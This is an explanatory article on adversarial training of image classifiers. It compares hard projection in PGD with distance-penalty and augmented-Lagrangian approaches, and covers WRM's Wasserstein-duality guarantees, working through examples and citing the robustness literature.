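# Distance Penalties in Place of Projection in Adversarial Training

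## What does the projection step do in adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, harder to fool. At each training step, an algorithm alters the training images to raise the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answers are), and the model then trains on the altered images. The alterations must stay small because an image changed beyond recognition no longer fits its label. Usually, the algorithm enforces a fixed limit on the distance from the original image through projection, which moves any image that exceeds the limit back to the nearest permitted point. Some alternative methods skip projection and subtract a penalty from the loss when choosing alterations. The penalty grows with distance from the original image, so a large change is favored only if it raises the loss by more than the penalty.

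### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single calculated step had altered each image.

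Their remedy builds the attack into training. Write x for the clean input (the original, unaltered image), y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation (the altered input minus the clean one) and θ for the model's parameters. Ordinary training picks θ to make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst perturbation in some allowed set S:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

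The max inside the brackets is the inner maximization, a search within each training step for the altered input with the highest loss. The min outside is training on the input it finds. The appeal of this form is that if even the worst δ in S gives a small loss, no attack confined to S can succeed.

However, a deep network's loss has many separate peaks, and no formula gives the highest one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran gradient searches from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The searches ended on many different peaks of nearly the same height. So a gradient search probably gets close to the worst case, though they acknowledge that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist.

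After the search produces an altered input, the algorithm updates θ as if that input were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

### Two distances and their balls

The set S is usually a perturbation ball of radius ε, which contains every input within distance ε of the clean one. The ball's shape depends on the distance measure. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate (in a colour image, one colour value of one pixel), so the L∞ ball is a box in which each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of the others. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If two coordinates change by 6 and 8 and the rest stay the same, the L∞ distance is 8 and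 the L2 distance is 10.

Radii for L∞ and L2 are not interchangeable. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, common choices are ε = 8/255 for L∞ and ε = 0.5 for L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a photograph by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 radius.

### One step of projected gradient descent

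Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search. Despite the name it climbs: it descends on the negative of the loss. Its update for an L∞ ball is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. The procedure in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) is typical. It starts from a random point in the ball and then repeats four operations:

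1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives one number per coordinate, positive where a higher pixel value would raise the loss.
2. Keep only the sign of each number, and move each coordinate by α in that direction.
3. If the result lies outside the ball, replace it by the nearest point inside (hard projection).
4. Clip every value to the valid pixel range, so that the result is still an image.

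Mądry and colleagues use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose, since every coordinate moves by exactly α whatever the size of the gradient there. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that taking the sign amounts to dividing each coordinate of the gradient by its absolute value. PGD is therefore the standard projected gradient method with an unusual step-size rule, which can keep it from converging even on convex problems.

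For an L∞ ball, the nearest point is easy to find because the coordinates do not interact. The squared distance from a point u to any candidate is a sum with one term per coordinate, and each coordinate has its own limit, so each term can be minimized separately:

$$\Pi_\infty(u)_i = \min\big(\max(u_i,\; x_i-\varepsilon),\; x_i+\varepsilon\big)$$

This is clipping. The valid pixel range is also a box, and two overlapping boxes intersect in a box, so operations 3 and 4 together project exactly onto the valid images in the ball, as Tao and colleagues point out.

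Projection onto an L2 ball shrinks the whole perturbation instead:

$$\Pi_2(u) = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{u-x}{\lVert u-x\rVert_2}\quad\text{if } \lVert u-x\rVert_2>\varepsilon,\qquad \Pi_2(u)=u \text{ otherwise}$$

The triangle inequality implies that no point in the ball is closer to u than ‖u − x‖₂ − ε, and the rescaled point lies at exactly that distance. For the earlier perturbation (6, 8) and a radius of 5, L2 projection gives (3, 4), which is half as long and has the same direction, while L∞ projection gives (5, 5), which has a different direction.

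In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) train with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and ε = 8/255, the same settings as several earlier papers. Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the 0–255 scale, the search starts from the clean image, and a higher value always raises the loss. The first four steps take the pixel to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth takes it to 110 and the projection returns it to 108. The same happens at every later step, so six of the ten steps leave the pixel unchanged. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have moved, the pixel steps back to 106 and the projection does not change it. A nearly black pixel with value 3 has less room and can range only from 0 to 11.

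PGD needs the projection here because ten steps of 2 could add up to 20. Tao and colleagues describe an older attack that starts at the clean input and sets the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, so it can never leave the ball and needs no projection. PGD's longer reach is useful because a random start might put the pixel at 92, the wrong edge, and it would then need eight steps to get to 108.

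PGD training is adversarial training on examples made this way. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write that min-max training has consistently withstood attacks tailored to it, while most rival defences have not. Its drawback is that every PGD step needs its own gradient, so K steps make training take roughly K times as much computation. The projection adds almost no computation.

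### Measuring robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) makes explicit that this share is of all test inputs, so an image the model misclassifies without any attack counts as a failure in both measures. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps at ε = 8/255. It reached 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% natural accuracy with ordinary training.

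A weak attack misses some adversarial examples and so overstates a model's robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

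Croce and Hein retested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under the first PGD variant and 0% under the full set of attacks. The model from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, falling to 44.04%. Such gaps also appear in recent work. Gonçalves and colleagues report that a standard PGD-trained network has 85.04% natural accuracy, 49.12% under 20-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack. A 20-step PGD score for one method is therefore not comparable to an AutoAttack score for another.

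AutoAttack also applies a hard radius. A model trained without projection still has to pass a test that has a sharp edge.

### Reasons to drop the projection

The hard limit is equivalent to a distance penalty that is zero inside the ball and infinite outside it. Within the ball, a change of 8/255 is penalized no more than a change of 1/255. Since the sign step ignores the size of the gradient, a pixel will move all the way to the edge for a negligible gain in loss. An ordinary distance penalty applies to every movement. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) compares PGD training with a version in which the search maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance, with no ball. The altered input then moves outward only while the loss grows faster than the penalty.

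The limit is also the same for every example, and one radius may not suit them all. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case in which a line is cut into strips of width ε, with labels that alternate from strip to strip. A classifier that gets every clean point right has a robust accuracy of zero, because every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. Real data are less extreme, but some images are surely closer to another class than others are. Several methods therefore keep the ball but vary its size. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026), for instance, gives each class its own perturbation size when some classes have far more training examples than others.

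In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) report another problem with fixed perturbation sizes, this one in single-step training. A network trained on one-step perturbations of a single size had high accuracy against one-step attacks at some perturbation sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply at others, including some smaller than the training size. They call this epsilon overfitting. Their method varies the step size and clips only to the valid pixel range, not to the ball, and they cite earlier work that also removed the clipping step. Projection is therefore not essential, at least in that setting. However, the random start and a cap on the step size still bound the perturbation, and single-step training is far more prone to this failure than ten-step PGD.

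Clipping and rescaling work for L∞ and L2, but some distances have no simple projection formula. One is the Wasserstein distance between two images (roughly, how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one into the other). *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) had to develop a special algorithm for it, which only approximates the projection. Distances meant to follow human perception raise the same difficulty. A penalty requires only a way to compute the distance and its gradient.

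Projection is still a reasonable default. For L∞ and L2 it is exact and adds almost no computation, and it keeps the training examples within the same radius that the test will use.

### Penalizing distance and penalizing the response

The word "penalty" turns up all over adversarial training, usually for something other than distance. The best-known case is TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose. It minimizes

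$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

where f(x) is the model's output and B(x, ε) is the perturbation ball. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalizes the model's response, meaning how far its output shifts between the clean input and the altered one. The search for x′ is still PGD, with a projection onto the ball after every step.

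Training changes the model to reduce a response penalty, whereas a distance penalty restrains how far the search moves the altered input from the clean one. Increasing their weights therefore has opposite effects. In TRADES, the response penalty has weight 1/λ. When Zhang and colleagues raised this weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and natural accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. A heavier distance penalty makes the training attack milder, because it keeps the altered inputs closer to the clean ones. The notation can also be confusing, since λ divides the penalty in TRADES but multiplies it in most distance-penalty methods.

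Newer response penalties follow the same pattern. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) adds a term for the squared change in the model's logits (its raw class scores) and leaves the inner maximization unchanged. Other methods, which Johnson and Rim survey, penalize the slope or curvature of the loss around the clean input. They skip the inner search for an altered input, so they have no distance to limit.

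A method can also use both kinds of penalty. Bui and colleagues rewrite TRADES so that the search maximizes the change in the model's output minus a multiple of the distance. This keeps the response penalty and removes the hard boundary of the ball.

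## When does a distance penalty give the same answer as a hard limit?

Distance penalties are older than PGD. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest perturbation that makes a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They could not project onto the set of images that the network gives that label, because no simple formula describes it. Instead, they minimized the network's loss for the wrong label plus c times the size of the perturbation, and tried different values of c until they found a small perturbation that worked. They noted that this gives the exact answer when the loss is convex, but only an approximation for a neural network.

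Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved the weight to the other term:

$$\min_\delta \; D(x,\, x+\delta) + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

Here D is the distance, and f is zero or less exactly when the network gives the chosen label. A larger c produces a larger perturbation, whereas in the earlier attack it produces a smaller one. Carlini and Wagner state that for some c the solution matches that of the constrained problem. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. They therefore searched for the smallest c that worked. When they compared versions of the attack, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image.

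Any penalty attack can also end without satisfying the constraint, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes.

No single value of c would have worked for every image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) recorded the best value for each MNIST image, which ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values. Their own attack uses projection instead of a penalty. After each step, it rescales the perturbation to lie on a sphere around the clean input, then shrinks the sphere if the image fools the network and enlarges it if not. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs took less than 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's method.

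### The constrained and penalized problems

These attacks minimize distance subject to a wrong answer. The inner maximization in adversarial training is the mirror image, because it maximizes the loss subject to a limit on distance:

$$\max_\delta L(x+\delta)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\;\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The penalized form removes the limit and subtracts a distance penalty:

$$\max_\delta \; L(x+\delta) - \lambda\,\varphi(\lVert\delta\rVert)$$

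where φ never decreases as the perturbation gets longer. Apart from results with a named source, the calculations from here on are original working and need only elementary calculus.

Suppose δ* solves the penalized problem and has length r*. Any perturbation of length r* or less has a penalty no larger than that of δ*. If one of them had a higher loss, δ* would not solve the penalized problem. So δ* is also the worst perturbation in the ball of radius r*, and every penalized solution is a hard-limit solution for some radius. But this radius depends on the weight and the example rather than being chosen directly, and it may be far from ε. A hard-limit solution, in turn, may not solve the penalized problem for any weight.

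### A linear loss under three penalties

The differences are easy to see with a linear approximation of the loss, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Among all perturbations of L2 length r, the one along g raises the loss most, by r‖g‖, so the hard limit gives a perturbation of length ε along g. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) obtains the same kind of step with a multiplier on the squared distance, which must be proportional to ‖g‖.

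A penalty that depends only on the perturbation's length does not change the best direction, so we only need to choose the length r that maximizes r‖g‖ − λφ(r). We illustrate this with ε = 0.5, the usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10, and three examples whose gradients have lengths 0.5, 2 and 8.

The quadratic penalty is (λ/2)‖δ‖². Setting the derivative ‖g‖ − λr to zero gives

$$r = \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lambda}$$

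A perturbation has length exactly ε when the penalty weight is ‖g‖/ε, which is 1, 4 and 16 for the three examples. A shared weight of 4 gives lengths of 0.125, 0.5 and 2. The average movement could be about right even though only one example in three ends up at the intended radius.

The hinge penalty, λ·max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε), is zero inside the ball and grows linearly outside it. In the linear problem, moving outward raises the loss by ‖g‖ per unit of distance, and beyond ε it also raises the penalty by λ per unit. If λ is greater than ‖g‖, the best length is exactly ε, however much greater λ is. If λ is smaller, moving outward always increases the objective, so the linear problem has no finite solution. (For a real image, the perturbation would still stop somewhere, because pixel values have limits and the loss eventually levels off.) A penalty that reproduces the constrained solution at a finite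 weight is called exact.

Carlini and Wagner used a version of the hinge in their L∞ attack. They first tried penalizing the L∞ distance, which depends only on the coordinate with the largest change. Gradient descent would reduce that coordinate while another grew past it, then reverse, and make almost no progress. They replaced the distance with the sum of the amounts by which coordinates exceed a threshold, and multiplied the threshold by 0.9 whenever every coordinate fell below it. For a linear loss and a fixed threshold, this kind of penalty gives the same answer as a hard limit once its weight exceeds the largest absolute value of any gradient coordinate.

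The two-slope penalty charges for movement everywhere, but more steeply outside the ball. Its slope is λ up to distance ε and λ/τ beyond it, with the temperature τ below 1. Bui and colleagues build their soft-ball method, which keeps training examples near the ball without a strict edge, on a penalty of this shape. For a linear loss there are three outcomes:

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \lVert g\rVert<\lambda\\ \varepsilon & \text{if } \lambda<\lVert g\rVert<\lambda/\tau\\ \text{no bound} & \text{if } \lVert g\rVert>\lambda/\tau\end{cases}$$

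The table gives the length of the perturbation for each example.

| Gradient length | Hard limit | Quadratic, λ = 4 | Hinge, λ = 4 | Two-slope, λ = 1, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | no bound | no bound |

Raising the hinge weight to 10 gives 0.5 in every row, which no quadratic weight can do. The two-slope penalty gives 0.5 in every row only when its inner slope is below 0.5 and its outer slope is above 8, as with λ = 0.4 and τ = 0.04.

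The two-slope penalty approaches a hard limit for all examples only if λ shrinks toward zero while λ/τ grows. Making τ very small is not enough, because τ affects only the outer slope. The penalty is the sum of a hinge with slope λ(1/τ − 1) and the term λ‖δ‖, which does not depend on τ. Because of this second term, an example with a gradient shorter than λ stays at its clean input. The smallest gradients probably belong to images that the model already classifies with confidence, so a large λ would leave those images unaltered.

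### Projection as a gradient step

The hinge has a kink at the edge of the ball, where its slope jumps from zero to λ. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter, points out that a penalty of this type can solve a constrained problem in a single minimization, but that the kink may complicate the search. A common way around this is to square the excess distance. With the penalty (ρ/2)·max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε)², a linear loss gives

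$$r = \varepsilon + \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\rho}$$

The squared penalty always overshoots the limit. With ‖g‖ = 2 and ρ = 100, the perturbation's length is 0.52 instead of 0.5. *The Stochastic Proximal Distance Algorithm* (2022) gives the general rule that a squared penalty recovers the constrained solution only as its weight goes to infinity. In practice, people use a very large weight, and *A Sharper Computational Tool for L2E Regression* (2022) suggests 10⁸.

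The squared penalty has a close connection to PGD, however. Take half the squared distance from a point u to the ball. As *A Sharper Computational Tool for L2E Regression* records, its gradient is u − Π(u), the vector from the nearest permitted point to u. A gradient step of size 1 down this penalty therefore lands on

$$u-\big(u-\Pi(u)\big)=\Pi(u)$$

which is the hard projection. So PGD alternates a step up the loss with a full step down a distance penalty. This also works for the L∞ ball, as long as the distance from u to the box is the straight-line distance.

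A step of size s between 0 and 1 moves u only part of the way to its projection Π(u), to the point (1 − s)u + sΠ(u). *Linear Convergence of Projection Algorithms* (2016) calls this a relaxed projector. For the earlier perturbation (6, 8), which hard projection shortens to (3, 4), a half step gives (4.5, 6), which has length 7.5 and is still outside the ball of radius 5.

Partial projection changes where the search settles. In the earlier example, hard projection returned a pixel with clean value 100 to 108 after every step of 2. If projection removes only half the excess over 108, the pixel goes from 108 to 110 and back to 109, then to 111 and back to 109.5, and its value after projection approaches 110. In general, if projection removes a fraction s of the excess, the pixel settles 2(1 − s)/s above the limit, which is half a unit when s is 0.8.

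Pulling the input toward its clean version differs from projecting it, although both are gradient steps on squared distances. Half the squared distance from u to the clean input x has gradient u − x, so a full step down this penalty returns to x and erases the perturbation. A partial step of size s multiplies the perturbation by 1 − s, whether or not u is already in the ball. For the perturbation (6, 8), a half step gives (3, 4), which happens to equal the projection. A second half step gives (1.5, 2), while a second projection leaves (3, 4) unchanged because it is already in the ball.

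The pull can have the same effect as a hard limit if its strength is right. With s = 0.2, the example pixel approaches 108, where each loss step moves it to 110 and the pull then removes a fifth of its ten-unit distance from the clean value. But if the loss step were 1 instead of 2, the same pull would hold the pixel near 104, while hard projection would keep the limit at 108. The pull also acts on pixels far from the limit, so a pixel whose gradient often changes sign will drift back toward its clean value.

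### Losses that are not concave

In the linear case, the quadratic penalty fails only because different examples need different weights. Some weight works for any single example. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a general form of this single-example result for convex minimization, which corresponds to maximizing a concave loss. If Lagrange multipliers exist at the constrained solution, using them as the weights makes that solution optimal for the penalized problem too. A Lagrange multiplier is, roughly, the rate at which the best value would improve if the limit were relaxed.

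Because a neural network's loss is not concave in its input, there may be no penalty weight that gives the same answer as a hard limit. Suppose the loss rises by 3r² at distance r from the clean input, so it gets steeper with distance, and valid pixel values allow a distance of at most 2. A hard limit of 0.5 gives r = 0.5. With a quadratic penalty of (λ/2)r², the net gain is (3 − λ/2)r². The best distance is then 2 if λ is below 6 and 0 if λ is above 6. At exactly 6 every distance ties, so no value of λ singles out 0.5.

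Ramirez and colleagues give a similar example, in which the task is to minimize cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. With any weight below 1 on sin x, the solution is π/2, which breaks the limit. With any weight above 1, it is 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. Even the correct Lagrange multiplier does not recover the constrained solution. This is because, on a plot of the best achievable objective against the constraint level, minimizing a weighted sum can reach only the points of the curve that lie on its convex envelope, so it misses any stretch where the curve is concave.

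The hinge penalizes only violations, and it stays exact for non-concave losses under a mild condition. Suppose the loss never changes by more than K per unit of distance. Moving a point from distance d outside the ball to its projection lowers the loss by at most Kd and removes a penalty of λd. If λ is greater than K, the projection always has the better total, so the best point must lie in the ball, where the penalty is zero. Lange and Keys (2015), in *The Proximal Distance Algorithm*, attribute this exact penalty to the mathematician Frank Clarke. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) adds that when λ equals K, the constrained solution is still optimal, but points outside the ball may tie with it.

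In the 3r² example, the loss is steepest at distance 2, where its slope is 12, so any hinge weight above 12 works. Comparing the two endpoints shows that anything above 7.5 is enough. However, this guarantee applies only to the best point overall, which a gradient search may not find. With λ = 8, the best distance is 0.5, but beyond about 1.33 the loss rises faster than the penalty, so a search that steps past that point will continue outward to 2. Hard projection would have returned it to the ball immediately. For a real network, K is also unknown and may be very large, and a very large weight makes the kink at the edge harder for a gradient method to handle.

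Lange and Keys also cover penalties other than the distance itself, provided the penalty is zero on the permitted set and grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Carlini and Wagner's preferred f is zero once the network gives the chosen label and otherwise equals the gap between two of the network's raw class scores. Their statement that a matching c exists is therefore right wherever that gap grows at some minimum rate away from the boundary, though it need not hold for every f they list.

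Even when a matching weight exists, it may work poorly for most of the search. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near clean images and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial examples, a ratio of about 500,000. A weight that lets the search leave the clean image therefore makes the distance term negligible by the time the search reaches an adversarial example. They got much better results with a loss based on the gap between class scores, which changes almost linearly from the clean image to the adversarial example.

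*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) proves that a quadratic penalty can give the same answer as a hard limit even for a non-concave network. The method computes an upper bound on the curvature of the network's output. If the penalty weight is at least as large as this bound, every local solution of the penalized problem is also a global one, so a gradient method can solve it. If the solution also lies exactly at the chosen radius, it is the worst case in the ball. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) relies on the same effect of a large weight during training.

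Both conditions have to hold. In the 3r² example, the curvature is 6, and any weight above 6 makes the problem easy to solve, but the solution is 0 instead of 0.5. For the reverse problem of finding the closest adversarial example, Singla and Feizi could prove their answer was exact in 44.17% of cases with a two-layer MNIST network, 22.59% with three layers and 19.53% with four. Their bound requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU networks. These results are impressive for a non-convex problem, but they fall far short of a guarantee for the deep networks in most adversarial training experiments.

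### Setting the weight for each example

If every example needs its own weight, an algorithm can adjust the weight while it searches. Augmented Lagrangian methods do this by combining a linear term with a squared one. In the simplest version, which aims for a length of exactly ε, the search maximizes

$$L(x+\delta)-\mu\,(\lVert\delta\rVert-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{\rho}{2}(\lVert\delta\rVert-\varepsilon)^2$$

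and then replaces μ by μ + ρ(‖δ‖ − ε). The multiplier μ goes up if the perturbation is too long and down if it is too short. Versions for an upper limit also keep μ from falling below zero, so that an example whose loss peaks inside the ball can stay there.

For a linear loss, one update of μ is enough to bring the perturbation's length to ε. If ‖g‖ = 8, ε = 0.5, ρ = 10 and μ starts at 0, the first search gives a length of 0.5 + 8/10 = 1.3. The update sets μ to 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the next search gives exactly 0.5. With ‖g‖ = 2 and the same ρ, the lengths are 0.7 and then 0.5, and μ becomes 2. In both cases μ ends up equal to the gradient length ‖g‖, which is also the threshold above which the hinge is exact.

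The method can also reach solutions that the plain quadratic penalty misses. For the loss that rises by 3r², setting ρ = 24 and starting from μ = 0 gives successive lengths of about 0.67, 0.44 and 0.52, which approach 0.5. The squared term is centred on the limit rather than on the clean input, so it can make the objective fall on both sides of the correct length. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which looks for one perturbation that works on many inputs, states that the multipliers help to satisfy the constraints without infinite penalty weights, and that the squared terms guide the search while the multipliers are still poor estimates.

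In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to the problem Szegedy and colleagues had posed, which was to find the closest image that the network misclassifies. The multiplier in their attack, ALMA, therefore weights the misclassification constraint. The standard method solves each penalized problem before updating the multiplier. This was too slow, so ALMA updates the multiplier after every gradient step. The multiplier rises while the network still classifies the image correctly and falls once the network misclassifies it.

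Updating the multiplier so often made it jump, so ALMA keeps a running average of it. On one MNIST image, this reduced the final L2 perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, ALMA also raises ρ by a factor of 1.2 if the attack has not yet succeeded and has made little progress.

On CIFAR-10, ALMA with 1,000 steps found adversarial examples for every image, at a median L2 distance of 0.38. Carlini and Wagner's attack took about 8,000 steps and reached 0.40. The difference was larger on MNIST, where ALMA always succeeded and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 40% of the time on average over four models, largely because it failed almost completely on one of them. For L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), some attacks designed for that distance found smaller perturbations than ALMA on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though they failed on some images.

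These results support using adaptive weights in attacks, where an evaluator can run hundreds of steps on each image. Adaptive weights are less practical in training, because even the short version of ALMA takes 100 steps, ten times as many as PGD training usually takes, and it would have to repeat them each time an image was used. A single fixed weight avoids this extra computation, but the radius then differs from one example to the next.

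## What does training with a fixed penalty weight guarantee?

A fixed penalty weight still controls how far the training data move on average. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, uses this fact in a training method usually called WRM (Wasserstein risk minimization). If the weight is large enough, the search for altered inputs provably finds the worst case, and the result gives an upper bound on the model's average loss under attack.

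PGD training prepares a model for an attacker who can alter each image within a ball around it. The attacker in WRM can replace the whole data distribution with another that is close in Wasserstein distance.

### Wasserstein distance and duality

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions P and Q is the least average cost of moving one onto the other:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big]$$

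Here c(z, z′) is the cost of moving an example between z′ and z, and Π(P, Q) contains every plan M that pairs the examples of P with those of Q. Suppose one dataset has points at 0 and 10 on a line, another has points at 1 and 12, and the cost is the squared distance. Moving 0 to 1 and 10 to 12 has an average cost of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Moving 0 to 12 and 10 to 1 has an average cost of (144 + 81)/2 = 112.5, so the Wasserstein distance is 2.5.

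In most of their experiments, Sinha and colleagues use the squared L2 distance between images as the cost, and make the cost infinite if the label changes. A budget ρ then limits the average squared distance. For example, ρ = 0.25 allows a root-mean-square movement of 0.5.

Ideally, training would minimize the worst average loss over all distributions within ρ of the data. For a deep network, nobody knows how to search that set directly. WRM therefore replaces the limit with a penalty and trains on what the paper calls the robust surrogate loss:

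$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

where ℓ is the loss, z₀ is the clean example and γ is the penalty weight. With squared distance as the cost, this is the quadratic penalty from before, with λ = 2γ. A duality theorem connects the surrogate to the original problem:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\big\}$$

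where P₀ is the data distribution. Half of the theorem is easy to check. By the definition of the surrogate, an example's loss after a move is at most its surrogate loss plus γ times the cost of the move. Averaging over all examples, with an average cost of at most ρ, shows that the left side cannot exceed γρ plus the average surrogate loss, whatever γ is.

The other half, that the best γ closes the gap completely, holds even if the loss is not concave. A single image with a non-concave loss may have no penalty weight that matches a given radius, but a distribution can split an image, moving a fraction of its probability far away and leaving the rest in place. Suppose the loss rises by r⁴ at distance r, the largest possible distance is 2, and ρ = 0.25. Moving everything by 0.5 raises the average loss by 0.0625. Moving one sixteenth of the probability by 2 uses the same budget and raises the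 average loss by 1. The right side of the theorem also gives 1, at γ = 4. At that weight, distances 0 and 2 tie in the penalized problem, so the weight gives the correct worst-case loss but does not determine how much probability to move.

Sinha and colleagues state the theorem for continuous losses and costs. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) extends it to any transport cost and any measurable loss, subject to a technical measurability condition.

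In training, WRM does not search for the best γ. It fixes γ in advance and accepts whatever average movement results.

### Average limits and per-example limits

PGD's limit on each example is a special case of a Wasserstein limit. The Wasserstein distance of order p averages the p-th power of the distance moved and then takes the p-th root. As p goes to infinity, the largest movement dominates. Chu (2026) proves in *Concave Certificates* that a limit of infinite order amounts to a separate limit for each example. With a finite p, the size of the perturbation can vary across inputs, as Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) note in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*.

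The three earlier examples, with linear losses and gradient lengths of 0.5, 2 and 8, show how large the variation can be. At γ = 2, their average squared distance is 1.42. A hard limit with the same root-mean-square distance would move each example by 1.19.

| Gradient length | Distance with γ = 2 | Rise in loss | Distance with hard limit | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 1.19 | 0.60 |
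| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 16.00 | 1.19 | 9.54 |
| Average | | 5.69 | | 4.17 |

The penalty produces a higher average loss because more of the allowed perturbation goes where the loss is steepest. Chu notes that an average limit always allows a worst-case loss at least as high as a per-example limit of the same size does.

This does not make WRM the stronger defence against the usual attacks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, treat the two limits as different threat models, and standard tests such as AutoAttack use the per-example limit. Training with the movements in the table would leave the first example almost unaltered, although a test with a hard radius would attack it with the same radius as the others. The third example would move four times the usual L2 radius on CIFAR-10, perhaps far enough in some cases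 to make its label doubtful.

### When the search has a single peak

The main theoretical advantage of WRM is that a large enough weight turns the inner maximization into an easy problem. Let L be the smoothness constant of the loss, meaning that the gradient with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. Along any straight line, the second derivative of the loss is then at most L. The penalty γ‖z − z₀‖² has a second derivative of 2γ along every line, so the second derivative of the penalized objective is at most L − 2γ. If f is that objective, then for any two points z and z′,

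$$f(z')\le f(z)+\nabla f(z)\cdot(z'-z)-\tfrac{2\gamma-L}{2}\lVert z'-z\rVert_2^2$$

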